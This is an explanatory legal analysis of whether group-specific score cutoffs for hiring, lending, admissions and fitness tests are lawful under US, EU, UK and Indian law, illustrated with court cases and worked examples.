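Section 106 covers sex as well as race, yet courts have allowed different fitness standards for men and women. The FBI required male trainees to do 30 push-ups and female trainees to do 14. Bauer, a male trainee who managed 29, sued. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled that because men and women differ physiologically, an employer may set different fitness standards for them if the standards are equally demanding.

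This reasoning treats the number of push-ups as a raw score and fitness as what the FBI wants to measure. If 14 push-ups by a woman and 30 by a man show the same fitness for their sex, the two cutoffs set one standard, much as two BMI cutoffs can set one standard of diabetes risk. The argument is weaker if the job requires a fixed amount of strength, such as enough to carry an injured person.

The ruling binds federal courts in only five states and does not extend to race. The Supreme Court has said it no longer accepts supposed inherent differences as a reason for racial classifications, though some physical differences may justify distinctions by sex.

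The armed forces have moved towards a single standard for combat jobs. Title VII does not cover uniformed personnel, so the rules depend mainly on Congress and the Department of Defense. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services to make physical standards for combat roles the same for both sexes. Under the fitness test the Army introduced that June, soldiers in combat specialties need 350 points out of 500 on a scale that is the same for both sexes, while other soldiers need 300 on scales that vary by sex. In September 2025, Hegseth told all the services to hold combat troops to the male standard.

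Police departments can still cite *Bauer* to argue for sex-specific standards. They also face less federal pressure over a single standard that fewer women meet. In February 2025, the Justice Department dropped several suits against police and fire departments, including one that challenged a fitness test because fewer women passed it.

### Public bodies and the Constitution

Government bodies must also comply with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Courts apply strict scrutiny to any racial classification by a public body, which requires the classification to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Classifications by sex face a somewhat easier test, but the government must still show that they are substantially related to an important aim.

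Accurate statistics about a group are usually not enough to justify treating its members differently. Starr (2023), in *Statistical Discrimination*, traces a series of cases in which the Supreme Court refused to let governments treat people differently on that basis. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Court struck down a law that set a higher drinking age for men. According to the state's figures, young women were less than a tenth as likely as young men to cause a drunk-driving accident. The Court objected that the law also restricted the many young men who did not drive drunk.

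The drinking ages in *Craig* were group-specific thresholds, and the state defended them as a way to control risk. The case is therefore a problem for the argument that a court should use a higher COMPAS cutoff for women because they reoffend less often than men with the same score. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), however, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores that took account of sex, partly because doing so made the scores more accurate. The defendant had argued that this use of sex violated due process, not equal protection, so the court did not settle the equal protection question that *Craig* raises.

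In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan admissions policy that automatically gave every applicant from certain racial minority groups 20 extra points on a 150-point scale. Since 100 points guaranteed admission, this had the same effect as lowering their cutoff by 20 points. On the same day, however, the Court allowed a law school to consider race as one factor in an individual assessment.

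*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) largely ended the second approach too. The Court held that courts could not measure whether Harvard and the University of North Carolina had achieved their diversity aims, and that their policies disadvantaged some applicants because of race and had no clear end. Universities may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, but they must judge the applicant's own experience. A lower cutoff for everyone in a group does not do this, because it depends only on group membership.

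A public body can still argue that it is repairing specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. Ho and Xiang argued in 2020 that this offers a better legal basis for fairness adjustments than diversity does. They drew on government contracting cases, in which courts ask a city for statistical evidence of past discrimination and compare the size of the remedy with the harm. Under their approach, a public lender whose own unlawful practices had caused part of a gap in acceptance rates could justify closing that part of the gap, but not all of it.

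This route is narrow because the Supreme Court does not accept the effects of discrimination in society as a sufficient reason. If discrimination by private employers caused the gap, a public lender could not use it to justify separate thresholds by race.

### When the adjustment harms Black claimants

The National Football League used the same technique as the employment offices, but to Black people's disadvantage. In 2015 a court approved a settlement between the league and more than 20,000 former players over brain injuries. Players claiming payment for cognitive decline took a set of tests, and the scoring compared Black players with other Black people. Because that group's average score was lower, a result that counted as impaired for a white player could count as normal for a Black player.

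A lower norm helped Black applicants in the GATB, where a high score led to a job, but in the settlement, where a low score led to money, it meant that Black players had to be more seriously impaired to qualify. Starr reports that the public terms of the settlement did not mention the adjustment, which appeared only in a confidential manual for doctors. The league also appealed some awards when doctors had not applied the adjustment.

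The league said the adjustment helped estimate how well a player would have performed before injury, which is an argument about accuracy. If two players now have the same score, the one who started lower has lost less. But race is a crude way to estimate one person's starting point. The league already gave cognitive tests to players entering its draft, and doctors might have learned more about an individual from earlier results of that kind.

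Two Black former players, Najeh Davenport and Kevin Henry, sued in August 2020 under a federal law against racial discrimination in contracts. A judge dismissed the case on procedural grounds in March 2021 but sent the original settlement's parties to mediation. That October they proposed a scoring method that ignored race. By August 2022, an initial 61 players whose claims had failed under the old method had qualified for payments. No court ruled on whether the adjustment was legal.

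Starr thinks it was clearly illegal, and objects to similar practices in criminal cases and medicine. Prosecutors have persuaded courts to adjust the intelligence scores of Black and Hispanic defendants upwards, which can make a defendant eligible for execution by raising the score above the cutoff for intellectual disability. Some medical formulas make it harder for Black patients to qualify for treatment. Starr argues that the legality of a racial adjustment should depend on whether it deepens or reduces inequality, a test that would treat the football settlement differently from the GATB. Starr acknowledges that the Supreme Court does not accept this distinction.

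### Which uses of race count as discrimination?

Bent looks for ways to justify race-aware models as affirmative action, as do Ho and Xiang. Kim (2022) argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that this is the wrong starting point, because many ways of considering race do not discriminate against anyone and so need no special justification. A designer can, for example, check whether the training data represent Black applicants properly, collect better records, or choose a different outcome for the model to predict. None of these steps gives an applicant a different decision because of race.

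Kim argues that a prediction problem has no single correct model, because several models may be equally accurate overall but rank individuals differently. So if an employer chooses the one with the smallest racial gap, a white applicant who would have done better under another model has not lost anything they were entitled to. Kim expects courts to find some other strategies illegal and considers the legality of others uncertain, including some models that use race when making predictions.

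This defence works poorly for separate thresholds because, once the employer has chosen a model and its scores, anyone can see who would have been accepted under the other group's cutoff. Kim's argument is much stronger for changes made before the scores exist.

Hellman also defends race-conscious design and reads *Ricci* narrowly. According to Starr, Hellman thinks the case was unusual because New Haven abandoned a procedure that identifiable people had already relied on. If the ruling covered every neutral policy that officials chose with race in mind, it would threaten policies in many fields. Starr agrees, and notes that the Supreme Court has never applied strict scrutiny to a policy that ignores race in individual decisions and aims to reduce racial gaps.

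Courts have largely supported that view so far. A Virginia school board changed the admissions rules of a selective school partly to increase diversity, without letting officials see applicants' race. A district court struck the policy down in 2022, but an appeals court upheld it in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. Such group-blind substitutes are therefore legally safer than separate thresholds, though they usually reduce accuracy more.

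### The retreat from disparate impact

Since 2025, the federal government has tried to remove the pressure that disparate-impact law puts on neutral rules. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to stop prioritising disparate-impact enforcement and to begin repealing regulations that relied on disparate impact. In September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil rights rules for organisations that receive its funding. The Federal Trade Commission ended its disparate-impact enforcement in August 2026, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

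The disparate-impact rule for employment is in a federal statute, so an executive order cannot repeal it, and workers can still sue their employers. The Justice Department's funding rule existed only as a regulation. The Supreme Court decided in 2001 that private individuals could not sue to enforce such regulations, so the repeal leaves people with no disparate-impact claim against, for example, a police department that the Justice Department funds.

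These changes reduce the legal risk to organisations of using a single threshold, particularly where federal agencies were the main enforcers, but they do not reduce the risk of using separate thresholds. An employer that once considered separate thresholds because it feared a disparate-impact suit now has less reason to use them.

### Lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. If groups A and B were races, a bank that lent to members of A with scores above 0.6 and members of B with scores above 0.4 would plainly be treating applicants differently by race. It could not defend itself by showing that the two thresholds gave equal true positive rates.

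Age is a partial exception. Regulation B, which implements the Act, lets a lender use age as a predictor in a statistically sound scoring system, as long as the system does not count being 62 or older against an applicant.

The Act also allows special purpose credit programmes for people who would otherwise struggle to get loans. A programme could offer easier terms to a group that lenders had underserved, which made it the clearest legal route to group-specific lending standards. Non-profit organisations can run such programmes for their members or for economically disadvantaged people. A for-profit lender must follow standards set by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB).

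In November 2025, the CFPB proposed to remove disparate impact from Regulation B, narrow the rule against discouraging applicants, and stop for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex in special purpose programmes. It completed its changes in 2026. That June, it withdrew 2020 guidance on setting up these programmes (PYMNTS, *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers*, 2026), calling it outdated after the rule change (Law360, *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*). In August, seven federal agencies withdrew a 2022 statement that had encouraged lenders to offer such programmes (Volkova, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*, 2026).

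The rollback has blocked much of the direct remedy and weakened the main legal challenge to neutral rules. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations sued the CFPB in Massachusetts over three protections that the agency had eliminated or narrowed (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This was the second suit against the rollback, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

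Even if the groups win, programmes based on race will remain risky. In 2024 an appeals court held that a grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women probably violated the law against racial discrimination in contracts, which the football players had also used. A loan is a contract too, so a rejected applicant could try the same argument against a lender.

Mortgage lenders are also subject to the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, that people can bring disparate-impact claims under that Act. The CFPB cannot change this by amending Regulation B. A mortgage lender that uses a single threshold can therefore still face a private disparate-impact suit. The risk is lower for a lender that makes only car loans or business loans.

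## How do other legal systems treat them?

Like US law, European Union law forbids most group-specific thresholds, but it lets an employer prefer the under-represented sex when two candidates are about equally qualified. India sets and publishes a different cutoff for each of several social groups in its public examinations, whereas US law forbids employers to use separate cutoffs like these.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU

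Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than others in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. An employer that requires a score of 0.6 from men and 0.4 from women directly discriminates against men. As Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, the employer can justify this only under a few exceptions written into the law. Good motives don't help, because a claimant does not have to prove intent to discriminate.

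The characteristics protected by EU directives depend on the sector. In employment they include sex, ethnic origin, age, religion, disability and sexual orientation, but in goods and services they are only sex and ethnic origin. The directives would not stop a bank from setting different cutoffs by age, although a member state's own law might.

Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the decision maker can show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. For example, the EU's Court of Justice found that a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits disadvantaged far more women than men, so the authorities had to justify it. A single threshold on a score can be challenged in the same way.

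The Court has no equivalent of the American four-fifths guideline. In one case, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to claim compensation for dismissal, and the Court doubted that this gap was large enough. The invented bank accepts 60% of group A and 30% of group B, a much wider gap. It would probably have to show that its score predicts repayment and that no method that discriminates less would serve the same purpose. Weerts and colleagues think a court might accept accuracy on test data as a justification, but they warn that accuracy measured against biased records is weak evidence of how well a model works.

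*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) finds a basic mismatch between European discrimination law and automated measures of fairness, because so much under that law depends on the facts of each case. No value of a parity measure guarantees that a classifier is lawful.

### Accurate statistics are not a defence

A 2004 EU directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but it let governments exempt them where accurate data showed that sex was "a determining factor", as a summary by the FRA, the EU's rights agency, puts it. A Belgian consumer group and two individuals challenged the exemption. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012, going further than many insurers had expected.

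The Court reasoned that the directive treated men and women as comparable for insurance purposes, so an exemption with no end date worked against the directive's aim. Insurers could no longer charge one sex more because that sex cost more to insure.

The ruling is a problem for thresholds that correct a score as well as those that produce parity. If women repaid more often than men with the same number of points, a lender that lowered the women's cutoff to reflect this would still treat men with the same points less favourably. The lender could reply that people with different risks are not in a comparable situation, which is also the natural defence of a lower BMI cutoff for South Asian patients. The Court rejected that reply for insurance on the basis of the 2004 directive, so the ruling does not settle the question for medicine.

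### When an employer may prefer women

EU law allows positive action, meaning measures that give an under-represented or disadvantaged group specific advantages. Three cases about public jobs show the limits of such measures.

In *Kalanke v Bremen* (1995), a man and a woman who worked for Bremen's parks department competed for a post as section manager. A conciliation board considered them equally qualified and chose the woman, because a local law gave women priority wherever they held less than half the posts at a given level. The European Court of Justice held that automatic priority was unlawful even when candidates were equally qualified. It added that the law sought equal representation at every level in place of the equal opportunity that was meant to produce it.

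Two years later, in *Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997), the Court accepted a similar rule for promoting teachers. Unlike the earlier rule, it allowed a man to be promoted if reasons specific to him justified choosing him. The Court observed that equally qualified men and women do not have equal chances, because employers may assume, for example, that women will interrupt their careers. Employers could use a preference to counteract such prejudice as long as they objectively assessed each male candidate's individual circumstances.

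*Abrahamsson and Anderson* (2000) concerned a chair in hydrospheric science at the University of Göteborg, which went to Elisabet Fogelqvist although the selection board had ranked Leif Anderson above her. Swedish rules required the university to prefer a sufficiently qualified woman unless the gap in merit was so great that choosing her would breach the requirement of objectivity. The Court found this disproportionate because the choice ultimately rested on sex, and held that limiting the scheme to a limited number of posts made no difference. An employer may still prefer a woman whose merits are "substantially equivalent" to a man's, again subject to an individual assessment.

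### Two cutoffs under these rules

Suppose group A consists of men and group B of women, and an employer uses their scores to fill 600 posts. It hires all 400 people who score 0.8 and needs 200 of the 500 who score 0.6. If it picks those 200 by lot, it hires about 420 men and 180 women in total. If it always prefers women at 0.6, it hires 300 of each, which achieves demographic parity with no loss in expected performance.

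Under *Kalanke*, the employer may not do this automatically. It would have to check, for each of the 300 men who score 0.6, whether something in his case outweighs the preference. The example also makes tie-breaks look more effective than they usually are, because its scores take only four values. A model that scores people to three decimal places produces few exact ties, so a preference between equals would change little unless the employer treated close scores as substantially equivalent. The Court gave no figure for how close they must be, but a cutoff of 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women would be very hard to defend, because it would admit women whom the employer considers less likely to succeed than the men it refuses.

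An employer has more freedom before the final hiring decision. In *Badeck* (2000), the Court let the German state of Hesse guarantee interviews to qualified women in sectors where they were under-represented, because an interview is only a chance at a job. A lower cutoff for shortlisting is therefore more likely to be upheld than a lower cutoff for hiring, if everyone shortlisted meets the job's requirements. The Court also allowed neutral criteria that tend to help women, such as ignoring career breaks for childcare, if the employer applies them transparently.

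These cases interpret the law on sex equality at work. The directives on ethnic origin and on goods and services also permit positive action, but leave member states to adopt the measures. A private bank that chose its own cutoffs by ethnic origin would therefore have a weak legal defence.

### Group-blind rules and proxies

A group-blind rule that favours women looks safer because it may count as indirect discrimination against men, which the employer can try to justify. But the Court treats the use of some proxies as direct discrimination because they are so closely tied to a protected characteristic. For example, it has held that refusing to hire someone because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination. It found no direct discrimination by ethnic origin when a lender ran extra identity checks on customers born outside the EU.

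Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022) that lawyers have focused too much on indirect discrimination, and that some common forms of algorithmic bias are direct discrimination. Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool is a plausible example, since it marked down applicants who had attended a women's college. The classification matters because an employer generally cannot justify direct discrimination, as Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues stress in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024).

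Some methods of reaching parity are open to the same argument. A model that gives long hair a little extra weight would probably fall under the rules on indirect discrimination, because many men have long hair. A model that infers each applicant's sex from the file and then applies that sex's cutoff is much closer to direct discrimination, even if nobody records sex.

Applicants may never find out which kind of model was used to assess them. Hacker argued in 2018 that victims will rarely be able to prove discrimination without access to the data and the model, and proposed using the powers in data-protection law to help enforce discrimination law.

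### Knowing who belongs to which group

European law restricts collecting the group data needed to set separate thresholds. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so an employer can check for gaps between men and women under the ordinary rules. Checking for gaps between ethnic groups is harder because processing the data requires an exception.

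The EU's AI Act created an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include most recruitment and credit-scoring systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus" in force since 27 July 2026, replaced it with a broader one, Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and the providers and users of other AI systems and models. All of these groups may process sensitive data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination.

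An organisation may use the data only if it cannot correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and record why it needed them. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

These conditions suit a one-time correction better than separate thresholds. A lender could use ethnic data to find that its model underestimates one group, retrain the model, and then delete the data. With separate thresholds, the lender needs to know each new applicant's group for as long as it uses them. Article 4a does not expressly rule out such continuing use, but it is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete. Even if Article 4a allows a lender to process the data, it does not change discrimination law, so it does not permit the lender to treat two applicants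 differently because of their ethnic origin.

Campaigners and regulators worried about the wider exception. Before the law passed, the EU's data-protection bodies recommended that such processing remain "strictly necessary", National Law Review reports, and the final text contains those words. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) still lists the handling of sensitive data among the safeguards that the Omnibus weakens or complicates. The Omnibus delayed many duties for high-risk systems until December 2027. Article 4a does not require users of high-risk systems, or anyone working with other AI systems, to look for bias.

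### The United Kingdom

British law started from the same directives and still resembles EU law. Section 159 of the Equality Act 2010 lets an employer prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group over an equally qualified rival. The preference must be proportionate, and the employer may not have a policy of always favouring the group.

In 2019 an employment tribunal ruled in favour of Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man whom Cheshire Police had rejected. The force had treated 127 candidates who passed an assessment as equally qualified and then favoured those from under-represented groups. Under the ruling, candidates are not equally qualified merely because they all passed, so an employer using a classifier cannot set one low threshold and then choose freely by group among the people who clear it.

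British data-protection law also separates checking for bias from acting on it more sharply than Article 4a does. One of its conditions lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality, but not to make decisions about a particular person. A bank can rely on this condition to measure its true positive rates by ethnic group, but not to look up which cutoff applies to an applicant.

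### India's published cutoffs

India's constitution guarantees equality but allows special measures for disadvantaged groups. Article 15 allows them in education. Article 16(4) lets the state reserve public posts for any "backward class" that it considers inadequately represented in its services. Since 2000, Article 335 has also allowed governments to relax qualifying marks for some groups in promotions.

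India's central government reserves 15% of posts filled by open national competition for Scheduled Castes (groups that others once treated as untouchable), 7.5% for Scheduled Tribes and 27% for Other Backward Classes. Another 10% go to poorer people outside these groups. The examining bodies publish the cutoff mark for each category. The table shows the percentile needed in the 2025 JEE Main, an engineering exam, to sit the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, and the final cutoff, out of 2,025 marks, in the 2023 civil service examination.

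| Category | JEE Main 2025, percentile | Civil service 2023, final mark |
|---|---|---|
| General | 93.1 | 953 |
| Economically weaker | 80.4 | 923 |
| Other Backward Classes | 79.4 | 919 |
| Scheduled Castes | 61.2 | 890 |
| Scheduled Tribes | 47.9 | 891 |

The gap between the highest and lowest cutoffs is 45 percentile points in the first exam but only 63 marks, about 3% of the total, in the second. Civil service candidates have already passed two stages, each with its own category cutoffs, so those who remain are more alike.

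The government fixes each group's share of the places, and the group's threshold is the score at which its places run out. Nobody chooses these thresholds to equalise error rates. The policy is closest to demographic parity, except that it sets shares of the places instead of acceptance rates among applicants.

In *Indra Sawhney* (1992), India's Supreme Court held that reservations should not normally exceed 50% of posts. But in 2022 it upheld the extra 10% for poorer people, which takes the total to 59.5%. In 2024 it let states divide the Scheduled Castes into smaller groups with their own shares, because some of these castes were much worse off than others.

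### Reserved candidates who pass the general cutoff

A reservation is meant to guarantee a minimum number of places, but it becomes a maximum if officials keep reserved candidates out of the general places. This happened when the Rajasthan High Court recruited clerks and assistants for 2,756 vacancies. *Meritorious SC/ST/OBC Candidates Must Be Treated as Open Category for Unreserved Posts* reports that the cutoffs for several reserved categories were higher than the general one. According to the judgment, published by the Supreme Court Observer, officials did not let candidates take the typing test, the next stage, if they beat the general cutoff of 196.3451 but missed the one for their own category.

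The invented groups show how this can occur. Suppose group B is a reserved category with 15% of the 600 posts.

| How the employer fills 600 posts | Hired from A | Hired from B |
|---|---|---|
| No reservation | 420 | 180 |
| 90 posts for B, the other 510 closed to B | 510 | 90 |
| 90 posts for B, the other 510 open to everyone | 366 | 234 |

In the second row, members of group B need a score of 0.8 and members of group A need 0.6, so the reservation leaves group B worse off than having no reservation. In the third row, the employer first fills the open posts from all applicants, then fills the reserved posts from the remaining members of group B. None of those remaining members can have a higher score than the lowest-scoring person who got an open post, so the reserved cutoff cannot exceed the general one.

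India's Supreme Court required the open approach in *Rajasthan High Court v. Rajat Yadav* (2025). General posts are open to candidates from every category, and Mittal (2026) reports in *Reserved Category Candidates Scoring Above Open Cut-Off Entitled To Open Category Posts* that the rule applies even to shortlisting. The Wire quotes the judges as saying that "it is merit and merit alone" that counts for an open post.

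The law is less clear for a candidate who used a lower cutoff at an earlier stage. In *Union of India v. G. Kiran*, decided on 6 January 2026, a Scheduled Caste candidate passed a preliminary exam under the relaxed cutoff and later claimed a general vacancy. The Court refused because the exam's rules limited general vacancies to people who had not relied on any relaxed standard, according to Verdictum. In March 2026, however, the Court told Maharashtra to include reserved candidates who had received relaxations but outscored general candidates, Deccan Herald (2026) reports. The outcome thus depends on the rules of each recruitment.

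Both approaches have merit. A candidate who beats the general cutoff in the final exam has shown the same ability there as anyone else who beats it. But a general candidate with the same preliminary mark as that candidate could not sit the final exam.

### What each system treats as the wrong

American law mostly treats classifying people by race as wrong in itself, which is why Congress could ban separate cutoffs on job tests without asking whether they helped anyone. The EU's rule on direct discrimination is similar, and after *Test-Achats* even an accurate classification by sex may be unlawful. But EU law also treats unjustified disadvantage as a wrong, so an employer may have to justify a single threshold that puts one group at a disadvantage. India's constitution lets the state classify people to remedy under-representation, and the courts mainly review how it does so.

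Given the same two cutoffs, an American or European judge would look first at whether the rule mentions the group, while an Indian judge would ask whether the group qualifies for a reservation and whether the total is within the limit. None of them would ask whether the cutoffs equalise true positive rates, which many computer scientists would check first. Demographic parity comes closest to having legal support, in India, but it also resembles the aim of equal representation that the European Court rejected in *Kalanke*.
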